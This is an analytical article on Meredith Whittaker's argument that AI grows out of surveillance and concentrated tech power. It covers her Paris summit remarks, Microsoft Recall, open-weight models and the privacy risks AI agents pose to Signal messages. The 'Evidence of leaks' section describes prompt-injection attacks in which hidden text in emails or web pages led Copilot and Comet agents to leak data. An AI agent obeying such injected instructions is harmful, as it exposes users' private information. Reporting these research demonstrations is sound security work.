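# Meredith Whittaker's critique of AI industry concentration at the Paris AI Action Summit

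## What Whittaker said in Paris in February 2025

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the American nonprofit behind the Signal messaging app. On 10 February 2025 she told a panel at the AI Action Summit in Paris that the large AI models then in use "are a product of the concentrated power in the tech industry". She also said that how companies might use the technology posed a "pretty profound threat" to personal privacy. *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy*, in the Irish Times, is the fuller of two press accounts of her remarks. In this argument, concentration means that a few companies control the data, computing power and routes to users that an AI industry needs.

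Whittaker treats companies' use of personal data and their share of the market as one problem, though people usually raise them separately, as privacy lawyers and competition lawyers do. She was already making this argument in May 2024, when she told the news agency AFP at the VivaTech startup fair in Paris that worries about surveillance and worries about AI were "two framings of the same thing", as The Star reported in *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss* (2024).

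### The summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third intergovernmental summit on AI, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists its five themes as "Public Service AI", the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

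The English name of the first theme varies. Finextra's *What to expect from the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) calls it "Public interest in AI", but the idea is usually called "public interest AI", which means AI data, tools and infrastructure built for social benefit and open to many users. Current AI, a partnership to fund such work, launched at the summit.

Whittaker's panel was part of the programme on Monday 10 February, a forum for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The heads of state held their plenary on the Tuesday. In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, called the public half of the summit a "rather cheesy media event" with a few low-energy panels.

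The Bletchley summit had been about safety, including the fear that advanced AI might one day escape human control. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) judged that by the Paris summit attention had moved "almost exclusively, to competition". It cited the €50 billion of public money that the European Commission's president announced there and President Macron's promise to simplify Europe's rules. This slightly overstates the change, since trust in AI was still one of the five themes, but the emphasis had shifted, and the organisers reflected that in the summit's title. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the switch from "safety" to "action" as a switch to AI adoption.

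Macron also announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. *AI Summit For Action Day 1*, by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, lists Amazon among the investors. Amazon is a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres at global scale and rents out computing. The other two most important hyperscalers are Microsoft and Google. This planned investment in AI adoption was the biggest news of the summit where Whittaker warned about adoption driven by investors' money.

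### Whittaker's career

Whittaker joined Google in 2006 and resigned in July 2019. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Meredith Whittaker*, she led product and engineering teams there, founded its Open Research Group, and co-founded M-Lab, a project that measures internet performance and publishes the data.

In 2018 Whittaker helped to organise the Google Walkout, in which more than 20,000 employees left their desks. Its formal demands dealt mainly with sexual harassment, unequal pay and the contract clauses that kept employees' complaints out of court. Anger over military AI also contributed, and accounts of her career sometimes present the walkout as a protest about AI. Employees opposed military AI more directly in the campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google was to develop machine vision for drones. Whittaker wrote a petition against the contract,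 more than 3,000 employees signed it, and Google did not renew the contract.

In 2017 she co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University with the researcher Kate Crawford. The institute studies the social effects of AI and the concentration of power in the tech industry. From late 2021 she advised Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. She became Signal's president in September 2022.

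Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and Signal itself cannot. Whittaker regards Signal's nonprofit status as part of the protection. She said at an event in New York in June 2024 that a for-profit Signal would very likely "be pushed to erode privacy guarantees", because collecting and using personal data drives the industry's economy. Axios reported the remarks in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024). She was describing the surveillance business model, in which a company earns money by collecting data about people's behaviour and using it to sell advertising, predictions or other services.

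Whittaker has a stake in this debate, because Signal's appeal rests on distrust of the companies she criticises. Signal is also tiny beside them. The Signal Foundation took in about $29 million in 2024 and spent about $38 million, neither of which would cover training one big model at the "hundreds of millions of dollars" Whittaker cited.

### The remarks of 10 February

Her first complaint was that the market was too hasty, "really pushing to integrate AI into every corner" without always considering the consequences. In this account, the push comes from the people selling AI, whereas the more familiar worry is that users will want too much of it.

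She then said that a system can be intelligent only about what it finds in data, which comes from the training set, human labour, and the prompts that users type in. By labour she presumably meant the work of labelling examples and grading a model's answers. This seems accurate as a description of how the models work, but it doesn't by itself support a conclusion about surveillance, because some data, such as a chemistry textbook, can be obtained without spying on anyone. Whittaker needs a further claim about whose data the companies use and how they got it. Her mention of prompts partly supplies that claim, because people now type things into chatbots that they would hesitate to tell a colleague.

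In her sentence about power, Whittaker referred only to "the bigger is better large-scale models", so her claim does not cover a small model that reads X-rays in one hospital. She described this kind of large-scale AI as a result of a few companies already having too much power, whereas the usual warning is that AI will give them too much. If she is right, a more capable or cheaper model does not remove the underlying concentration of power.

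Open-weight models are the natural test of that claim. Others can download and run these models' trained parameters, whether or not the maker publishes the data and code. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand noted that the French company Mistral promoted itself at the summit as an open alternative to OpenAI. Neither press account mentions Whittaker discussing such models on the panel.

The Irish Times reported Whittaker as saying that companies were cutting corners because they needed returns on "billions of dollars of investment". The Paris reports give no more specific figure. She had been blunter in New York the previous June, when she described companies that were "promising God and delivering email prompts" and were under "deep pressure" to earn something back.

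The only AI product Whittaker named, according to the reports, was Recall, a Microsoft Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Because Recall is part of the operating system, the software that runs a device and controls what each application can see and do, it can record what other applications display. The Irish Times described Recall as capturing the desktop every few seconds and saving the text in a file on the computer. Whittaker objected that anyone who broke into the computer would find that file.

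The Microsoft example illustrates haste better than it illustrates the surveillance business model. As the newspaper describes it, the screenshots are stored on the user's machine, and the risk is that an intruder could steal them. In the reported remark, Whittaker doesn't say that Microsoft reads the screenshots or uses them to sell anything.

Her point about democracy is recorded only in the reporter's paraphrase. It was that a handful of powerful people were deciding the future of AI based on their revenue plans, and that this had consequences for democracy. The reporter does not specify the consequences.

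### The second report

Mounier (2025) reported for the French broadcaster FRANCE 24 on a Monday afternoon round table about AI and democracy, where Whittaker said that AI was "born from the business model of surveillance". This supplies the step missing from her remark about data. She also said that data "can be used as a weapon" against American democracy.

Her example was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked espionage operation against US telecoms companies, including Verizon and AT&T, that made news in late 2024. The intruders took metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) on a vast number of users and targeted people around both presidential campaigns. Whittaker blamed backdoors, access points that the authorities had installed for their own use and the intruders then exploited.

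Salt Typhoon did not involve AI, but it resembles Recall in how the harm comes about. In both cases, someone creates a store of private information, or a way into one, for a purpose that may be legitimate, and an intruder exploits it. This supports a general rule against building such things, but gives less support to the claim that AI in particular grew out of surveillance. Mounier reports Whittaker's assertion of that claim but no evidence for it.

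The other speakers Mounier names are Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs; Marie-Laure Denis, who chairs the French data protection authority, CNIL; the Pakistani lawyer Nighat Dad; and Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD. These names are enough to identify the session. The President of Latvia (2025) had announced a panel for 13:00 Paris time that day, in the main programme, called "Privacy, Cybersecurity & Information Integrity: Leveraging AI to Protect Democracies". CNIL's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) announced Denis for a round table with nearly the same title. Neither notice mentions Whittaker, but The Irish Times also quotes Cormann alongside her, and two such panels seem unlikely.

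No one from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft was in the room, and Whittaker criticised their absence, though the Irish Times lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among those at the summit, and Knott adds Microsoft's Brad Smith. Neither report includes a response from Microsoft on Recall.

The panel didn't argue with her much either. Mounier says that Rinkēvičs shared her views, but the president's examples were Russian cyberattacks, sabotaged undersea cables and meddling in Romania's election. Denis wanted safeguards, starting with Europe's data protection law. Dad asked whether "democracies" meant only those of the Global North, and Cormann called for more international cooperation. Rinkēvičs came closest to Whittaker's subject when he said that companies want to reap the benefits of AI while countries probably have other priorities. That view is compatible with the agreement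 his government had signed with Microsoft two months earlier to develop a national AI centre.

### How far the record goes

Both accounts are short news stories that quote only a few sentences each. The FRANCE 24 quotations need extra care because the article was translated from French, so any remarks Whittaker made in English may have been translated into French and back.

One of Mounier's quotations can be roughly checked against *AI Summit Day 1*, French Tech Journal's English-language article on the same panel. Mounier quotes Dad as saying, "Moving forward without diverse voices is unimaginable." *AI Summit Day 1* quotes a speaker as saying, "We cannot take this progress forward when we are not including diverse voices." These are almost certainly the same remark, with the meaning preserved but the wording changed. It is therefore safest to read "born from the business model of surveillance"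 as Whittaker's meaning rather than her exact words. The substance is not in doubt, because Whittaker had told AFP much the same thing nine months before.

She had a second engagement that week. The École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite Paris university, hosted summit side events on AI and democracy on 11 February. ENS's speaker page, *Meredith Whittaker*, lists her on a French-language round table that evening about the "digital pivot" and about monopoly and democracy. The subject closely matched her argument, and the session was fully booked. The page indicates that the organisers expected her, but it doesn't describe the discussion.

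Later accounts of Whittaker's views tend to centre on AI agents, but she does not discuss them in either report of the Paris panel. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by operating other software, with little or no approval at each step. Recall is not an agent because it only monitors the screen and answers questions about what was there. It does not take actions such as booking a table or sending a message.

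She gave a fuller warning about AI agents the following month at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* summarises a session that July in which she took the warning further. In a later Bloomberg interview, which The Next Web covered in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, she objected that agents need access to people's messages, calendars and credit cards. She called Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor, the term FRANCE 24 reported she used in Paris for the holes in the American telephone network.

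## The argument that AI depends on surveillance and a few companies' infrastructure

When Whittaker told the Paris panel that AI was born from surveillance, she was summarising a history that starts in the 1990s. In rough outline, the American government left internet commerce to the market, advertising became the way to make money there, and advertisers paid more for better data about people. Network effects favoured the largest firms, so the early American companies pulled away from everyone else. They then had the data, computers and users that large AI models needed, and the models gave them a reason to collect even more data.

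### From the 1990s to large models

This chain starts in July 1997, when the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce. In it, the White House asked governments for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" and warned against assuming that the rules for telephones and broadcasting would fit the internet. Clinton told federal agencies to let the private sector lead and to encourage self-regulation, in an order printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

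Whittaker puts it more strongly. In a May 2024 speech accepting a German award, excerpted in jmason.ie's *Meredith Whittaker’s speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she said that the Clinton administration put "NO restrictions on commercial surveillance" and endorsed advertising as the internet's business model. "No restrictions" is an exaggeration, since Clinton signed a law in 1998 requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. But Congress passed no general privacy law, and still hadn't when she spoke.

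Matthew Crain's history of online advertising, *Profit over Privacy*, supports Whittaker's main point. According to the summary in College & Research Libraries' *Book Reviews*, Crain argues that officials and companies laid the groundwork for surveillance advertising by dismissing privacy protections as unrealistic. LSE's *Book Review* (2022) adds that Crain describes the American internet. France had Minitel, a network of home terminals conceived as a public good, which peaked in the mid-1990s. So a different arrangement was possible, although the internet later displaced Minitel.

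In March 2026, Whittaker explained to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence how an open market led to giant firms. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2026), she argued that communication networks are natural monopolies, meaning that high fixed costs and the advantages of size leave no practical room for a competitor. For example, nobody wants eighteen telephones, each connected to a different group of friends. Governments used to accept this and regulate the monopolist. The Clinton administration chose the market instead, and American companies got a lead of decades. She told the deputies that Europe has no equivalent companies because of this lead, not because of over-regulation or a lack of French inventiveness. China was able to build its own because it had a huge home market and shut out American technology.

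The telephone comparison suits messaging apps and social networks better than it suits AI, because a person gains little from using the same chatbot as her friends. Size still matters in AI because a model is very expensive to train and much cheaper to copy, but a newcomer with enough money can enter the market, and several have.

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies held, and "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs". She dates the change to a 2012 paper on an image recognition system, which Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* identifies as AlexNet. In the prize speech, she said that its methods went back to the 1980s and only the resources were new.

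AlexNet fits her argument poorly. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs that academics had gathered from the web and paid crowd workers to label. So the result that set off the boom didn't require a tech giant's computers or its records of people's behaviour. Her argument fits the following years much better. Google hired the three researchers within months, and the leading systems soon needed far more computing than a university could buy.

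Another weakness in the argument is the claim that surveillance paid for the computers. Advertising did pay for the data centres of Google and Meta. Signal's *NDSS Keynote* (2024) also lists Microsoft and Amazon as companies that conduct mass surveillance, but these two, the largest cloud companies, earn most of their money from shopping, software and rented computing. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, sells hardware. The history of these three companies explains concentration without surveillance as the main cause.

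### Where training data comes from

When Whittaker treats surveillance and AI as one problem, she conflates three claims, any of which could be true without the others. These are that training data comes from surveillance, that organisations use AI to watch people, and that only a few firms can afford the infrastructure.

Whittaker told AFP that AI systems need huge amounts of data that are "the derivatives of this mass surveillance business model", The Star reported. Whether she is right depends on the kind of data and on what counts as surveillance. A reasonable test for surveillance is whether a company recorded what people did while they were busy with something else, and used the record for purposes they hadn't chosen.

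Most of the text in a language model's first round of training comes from the public web, and most of that is not surveillance data, because people wrote it to be read. They may still object strongly to a company copying it. At a 2024 panel, CNN's Gianluca Mezzofiore accused tech companies of "stealing information and archives" from news organisations, but his complaint was about taking published work without permission. The looser word "derivatives" may fit some of this material, since many posts and photographs exist because advertising-funded platforms gave people a free place to put them. That is not true of Wikipedia, a staple of training sets.

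It is harder to say whether licensed data counts as surveillance. A newspaper that sells its archive to an AI company is not spying on anyone, but when Reddit agreed in 2024 to let Google train on its forums, it was selling posts that its users had written.

AI also depends on paid workers for labelling and grading. Whittaker told the French deputies that these workers are generally badly paid and live in the global South. If so, the companies should justify those wages, but a person who labels pictures under contract is not under surveillance in the relevant sense.

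Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is even further removed from surveillance. It inherits the flaws in the first model's data, but generating more of it requires no new surveillance. Neither does training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These alternatives matter for the last step of the argument. In *When AI systems are used, they are usually used for surveillance*, an undated Schweizer Monat interview apparently from 2023, Whittaker said that AI's "insatiable demand for data will naturally lead to more surveillance". The demand is real, but companies have found other ways to meet part of it.

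The collection of users' prompts comes closest to the surveillance Whittaker describes, because people type prompts to get an answer and the company may keep them and use them for training. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would train on the conversations of consumers, including paying subscribers, unless they opted out.

Whittaker went further before the deputies, saying that the dominant practice is to pool data from Alexa, Gmail, the web and connected devices and feed it into a model. If companies generally trained on private email, that would nearly prove her claim about data. But she offered no evidence at the hearing that they do, and Google had denied in November 2025 that it trains its Gemini models on Gmail messages.

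The claim is true of prompts and some platform data, but it is false as a general account of what large models learn from. It is much more accurate for the systems that choose advertisements, which learn from records of who clicked on what. Whittaker called these systems one of the most profitable uses of AI.

Subscriptions also complicate Whittaker's argument. Anthropic makes its money by selling subscriptions and access to its models, and it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. A company paid this way doesn't need to profile its customers for advertisers. At the New York event in June 2024, Whittaker told Axios that models are so expensive that companies will inevitably try to pay for them by selling personal information. OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would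 test advertisements in ChatGPT partly supports her prediction, but "inevitably" is too strong while businesses pay billions for the models themselves.

By March 2026 she was describing the business more broadly, telling the deputies that the industry is driven by collecting data and then selling the models made from it. That description covers subscriptions, but it also covers a company that trains only on licensed data, so "surveillance" can no longer be used to distinguish one business from another.

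### AI as a means of surveillance

The claim about how AI is used does not depend on this history, because a model trained entirely on licensed novels could still help an employer read its staff's messages. "Most of us are not the users of AI," Whittaker told AFP. Employers, police forces and governments use it on people, and its output can "classify, order and direct our lives" even when it is wrong.

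Her gravest example in the prize speech was Lavender. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army was using this system in Gaza to compare surveillance data about individuals with patterns drawn from suspected militants, and that it put those who matched on a kill list. The army denies using AI to identify militants. Whittaker added that the system "almost certainly" ran on large American companies' cloud services. She inferred this from the scale of the data involved, and it is the weakest part of the example, though the rest doesn't depend on it.

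Some of her other examples involve stored data but no AI. She told the deputies about a mother who went to prison after the authorities obtained her Facebook messages with her daughter. In the official record, the case is in Alaska and concerns contraception, but it is evidently the Nebraska abortion case she had described to Schweizer Monat. She also recalled that Google, when she worked there, reorganized its lobbying and staff around each new administration. The data remains when governments change, so a Gmail account opened years ago may come under rules that nobody expected.

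AI makes this worse because an archive of private messages used to be protected in practice by the work it took to read it. An official could search for a name, but couldn't go through ten million conversations looking for people who sounded disloyal. A language model can do that cheaply. Whittaker doesn't put it quite this way, but this is the best argument for treating stored data and AI as one problem.

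Whittaker goes too far when she says that AI systems are "usually" used for surveillance. Programmers use them to write code, and students use them to write essays. Even pattern recognition can help journalists check up on an army. Mezzofiore told the 2024 panel that CNN had trained a system to find bomb craters in satellite images of northern Gaza, which saved months of work.

### What the infrastructure costs

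In May 2024 Whittaker said that American cloud companies had "over 70%" of the world market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023, 62% in the same quarter of 2024 and 63% in that of 2025. Her higher figure may have included smaller American providers such as Oracle.

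CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), also using Synergy's data, puts the three companies' combined share higher, at 67%. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts Amazon at 28%, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14% for the last quarter of 2025, a total of 63%. A four-point jump in two quarters would be odd after years of gaining one point at a time, so the two figures probably measure slightly different markets. On either measure, the three companies' combined share has not fallen during the AI boom.

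Market shares are also changing. Amazon has been losing share to Google. CoreWeave, which rents out chips for AI, grew from almost nothing to one of the world's ten largest cloud providers in two years, but its quarterly revenue of more than $1.5 billion was still only a little over 1% of the market.

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. Amazon's plan comes to about $600 million a day. By comparison, Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds language models, raised more than $500 million in late 2023, which The Star's *Europe’s AI stars step out of US shadow* (2024) counted among the biggest single funding rounds in European tech.

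Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, spoke with Whittaker in May 2024 in a session recorded in Dailymotion's *Can We Have it “All” Safe, Profitable, and Ethical AI*. Andrulis said that the company built its first model of this type on a single graphics card and then faced competitors with "the deepest pockets". He warned that once a cloud provider knows a customer can't leave, "pricing changes". Whittaker said that large cloud companies supplied about 70% of early-stage funding for AI start-ups, often as credit for computing time, so the money came straight back to them. She gave the figure from memory and named no source.

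Whittaker's argument about infrastructure seems to hold despite the rise of Anthropic and OpenAI. Around 2023 she described Anthropic to Schweizer Monat as "effectively part of Google" and OpenAI as effectively part of Microsoft. That description no longer fits Anthropic, but the November 2026 filing that gave its revenue also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is some thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, although revenue was growing fast. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A newcomer can therefore reach the top if it can promise sums on this scale to the companies that supply the computing. Of Whittaker's three claims, the one about dependence on a few companies' infrastructure has the most evidence, at least for the largest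 models.

### Do open-weight models spread power?

The obvious reply is that if anyone can download a finished open-weight model, it matters less that only a few companies could afford to make it.

Arthur Mensch, who left Google's DeepMind to co-found Mistral, warned with Whittaker sitting beside him that American companies could end up "setting the editorial tone of the entire world". He argued that open models would prevent this, because a newspaper could adapt one and run it outside the big public clouds. He then compared Mistral with Signal, saying that anyone who wants a private conversation with a chatbot has to run the chatbot themselves, and that Mistral's models made this possible. Dailymotion's *AI, Trust and Media* has the exchange but doesn't date it. The Star quotes the same remarks and carries a photograph of Mensch in the debate at the VivaTech fair in Paris on 22 May 2024.

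Whittaker had already warned the same audience about American cloud providers, but she didn't answer the point about open models. The fair's organisers later gave the impression that she agreed with it. Albrecht (2024), in *Digesting AI from VivaTech 2024*, wrote that in her other session she promoted "decentralized, open-source AI development as an alternative". This paraphrase is probably loose, because she had earlier told Schweizer Monat that open source "doesn't solve the problems of competition, centralized control, or resource scarcity" in AI.

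Signal is a useful comparison because it doesn't own its infrastructure either. Whittaker told the French deputies that it rents servers from the big companies because it needs worldwide coverage and doesn't have the billions of dollars a year it would take to build its own. Encryption keeps those companies from reading the messages, so Signal can protect privacy even though it depends on a concentrated market. A company that runs an open model on its own machines gets the same kind of protection, whoever dominates the market. The protection is weaker on a rented server, because a model normally has to process a prompt in readable form.

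By 2026 the case for open models extended well beyond Mistral. The Record reported in November 2026, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Two Republican House chairmen called the trend a security risk and said that removing the models later would take years, though they have a political interest in emphasising the danger. Still, the report shows that companies in OpenAI's home market could decline to buy from OpenAI, as Mensch had promised.

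Whittaker (2026) gave her fullest reply that February in *Open Source*. She grants that reusing a model is useful, that running it on one's own premises may be necessary for confidentiality, and that inspecting the weights and training data helps people understand it. Signal itself uses a small open model to blur faces in photographs. But she argues that building AI still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that open models "don't challenge the concentration" in these or in distribution and technical standards. She had reached much the same view in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*, a 2024 paper in Nature with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West.

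Whittaker's reply about data and labour holds for making a model but much less for using one. Airbnb doesn't have to collect a training set or hire thousands of people to grade answers, because the Chinese developer has already done it. She is partly right about computing. Somebody has to run the model, and often that will be Amazon or Microsoft, but a customer is in a stronger position if it can move the model to another supplier. She also says in the same piece that large language models are too big to run on a device. That is true of the best ones, but Google and Apple were already putting small ones on phones.

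Her strongest point is about distribution. Microsoft can add an assistant to Windows and Google can add one to Android, and hundreds of millions of people will find it there without looking for it. A downloadable model has no such route to the public, and it mainly helps organisations that have engineers.

Whittaker is right that open weights don't end concentration, but if she means they have no effect on it, she is wrong. They reduce a developer's power to set prices, cut off customers or read what customers type. They give customers no say over the next model, however. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it indefinitely, but the developer decides whether to build a better one and whether to release its weights.

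## Why AI agents could expose private messages

Recall, the Windows feature that Whittaker criticised on the summit panel, copies messages from the user's screen, where encryption no longer protects them. She later warned that AI agents could expose messages through the same weakness.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. In the original design, Windows took a screenshot every few seconds, and software on the computer extracted the text and stored it in a searchable database. A user who typed "blue jacket" could find a shop's page or a chat in which a friend had mentioned the jacket. Windows didn't encrypt the database itself, and the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon showed that malicious software on the machine could copy it.

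Microsoft pulled Recall before its planned release. In a June 2024 post, the company promised to turn it off by default and to require a face, fingerprint or PIN before each search session. A second post that September described a stronger design, in which Windows encrypts the screenshots and the database, ties the keys to a security chip and decrypts the data only in an isolated part of memory. Microsoft also added a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Testers got this version in November 2024, and the general release followed in April 2025.

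When Whittaker objected in Paris that an intruder would find Recall's file, Microsoft had already replaced the design that made this easy. But jlund (2025) pointed out in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, on Signal's blog, that the revised Recall could still capture whatever Signal displayed, so private messages could still end up in the safer store.

End-to-end encryption can't prevent AI agents from exposing private messages, because it protects a message only until the recipient's device decrypts it. The operating system then has to display the text, and any program that can capture the screen can copy it.

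### The birthday dinner

Whittaker applied her critique to AI agents at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Signal Technology Foundation head issues warning over AI agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and messages the user's friends. In an undated Dailymotion clip, the agent instead plans a birthday party and books a restaurant.

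Suppose Ana asks an agent to arrange her birthday dinner. It needs her calendar to find a free evening, and the calendar also shows her medical appointments. It needs to control her browser to compare restaurants, and in Whittaker's version it also gets her search history. The restaurant or its booking service receives Ana's name, phone number and the date. To pay a deposit, the agent needs her card, whose details go to a payment company. It needs her contacts to know whom to invite, and Signal to send the invitations and read the replies.

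The agent puts all of this in one context window, the text a model can consider at once. If the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives the calendar entries and the friends' replies. Whittaker expected the servers to process them unencrypted, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Signal President Calls Out Agentic AI As Having 'Profound' Security and Privacy Issues*.

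The restaurant and the payment company learn only what they would have learned if Ana had booked the table herself. The company that runs the agent is the new recipient, and it can see everything at once.

Suppose Ana lets an AI agent read her Signal messages, and her friend Ben replies to an invitation by saying he can't come because he is in hospital. Ben never installed an agent, and he chose Signal because he wanted only Ana to know. Her agent can still read his reply, even though nobody has broken Signal's encryption. Reuter (2026) makes the same point in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* with a family chat that stops being private once Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarise it.

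Ana could always have exposed Ben's message by taking a screenshot or telling her sister. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* acknowledges this, saying that AI amplifies a problem that "has always been there". But Ana has to decide to take a screenshot, and she would probably hesitate over Ben's message, whereas an agent with access to her chats can copy it before she has read it.

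Whittaker's argument is weaker on how much access an agent needs. The Next Web summarises her view as saying that agents need near-total access to a person's digital life and are therefore "structurally incompatible" with end-to-end encryption. But an agent could help with the birthday dinner without seeing anyone's messages. It could write the invitation and leave Ana to send it from Signal and read the replies herself, which would be a little less convenient. The incompatibility comes from giving an agent the whole screen or app when the job requires much less.

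### Evidence of leaks

Even if Ana trusts the company that runs her agent, a stranger may be able to misuse it. *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as text in the same context, so it can follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user. Whittaker told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal messages "is an attack vector and that really nullifies our reason for being".

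Researchers have shown that such attacks work. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security reported that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been harmed. That August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration in which hidden text on a web page led the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to give away a user's email address and a login code.

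*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to companies that run AI models, then waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many of these providers, then disconnected three that together handled at most 0.5% of its traffic.

None of these cases involved Signal messages, and the first two were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts. They are good evidence that an agent with access to private messages can be made to leak them, but they don't show how often this happens.

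### Who controls the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft make the three main consumer operating systems, which Whittaker (2026) called "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim" in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. Signal can publish its code and have experts examine its encryption, but it can't stop Windows from reading the app's window, because Windows draws it. In March of that year, according to the Assemblée nationale record, she had asked the French deputies to make sure careless use of AI didn't undo the separation between operating systems and applications.

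Signal was always in this position, but the three companies now sell assistants that work better the more they can read. Signal also has little leverage over them. jlund wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting a platform that was no longer suitable for private apps, but leaving Windows would hurt Signal's users far more than it would hurt Microsoft.

Still, concentration explains only part of the danger. Whittaker's post also complains about agents from other companies that ask users for deep permissions during setup, such as Muse from Meta, which doesn't control the operating system on most of its users' phones or computers. A start-up with ten employees could build an agent that reads people's chats, and some users would install it. The three companies' power matters most for the remedy, because only they can give every app a reliable way to keep agents out.

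### What Signal has done

In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default. It used a setting for digital rights management, the technology film companies use to stop people copying their films. Screenshots of a Signal chat, including those taken by Recall, show only a blank window.

jlund acknowledged that screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision might not work properly with the block on. Signal therefore lets users turn it off after a warning. Microsoft had given developers no setting that would block only Recall, although it already excluded private browsing windows from Recall by default.

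On 20 November 2026 Signal announced similar protection for phones. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, can use what is on an iPhone's screen, and so can Google's Gemini on Android. On iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots by default with a setting called Block Siri AI. On Android, it blocks all screenshots only after it detects an assistant requesting to read the screen, and the block lasts until the user allows screenshots again. anoni.net's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains that the approaches differ because Signal can't tell when a user has tried to take a screenshot on many Android phones, so a permanent block would make screenshots fail without explanation.

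The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, welcomed the change. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) called it "a useful new barrier" and was pleased that users only had to update the app.

Signal's screenshot protection has several gaps. Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs, so it advises Mac users to exclude Signal in Siri's settings. Whittaker called the remedy incomplete, because an agent might also get messages from files on the device. Some agents use accessibility permissions, which let people with disabilities operate their apps. Operating system companies can't simply remove these permissions, because blind users depend on them. Ben's settings also don't affect Ana's devices, so an assistant may still read his message if she turns off the protection or reads the message on a Mac.

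The number of people exposed is also smaller than the announcement might suggest. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, according to anoni.net's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). At the end of November, Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English.

### What Whittaker wants

Whittaker's demands have become more modest. Around the start of 2026, she and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy, wanted companies to stop invasive uses of agents and keep agents out of apps by default, according to a summary in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*. An agent could then access Signal only if Signal's developers allowed it.

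In her November post, Whittaker asks for an easy way for developers to opt their apps out of AI access to files and notifications as well as the screen. She also asks for proper documentation, since Signal's staff had spent months investigating how the assistants on Android and iOS access data. An opt-out would be enough for Signal, which would use it the same day. It would give less protection to people using apps whose developers neglect to opt out or welcome the assistant.

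The request for documentation is reasonable because it wouldn't require Apple or Google to give up any feature, and without documentation neither Signal nor its users can tell what they are agreeing to. Whittaker said she was "cautiously optimistic" because some companies, including Google and Apple, were talking to Signal.

### Consent and usefulness

The companies can answer that people want these features and can decide for themselves. According to Nolan, Meta says that its AI features start only when users choose them and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning your chats* that Gemini can already order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps.

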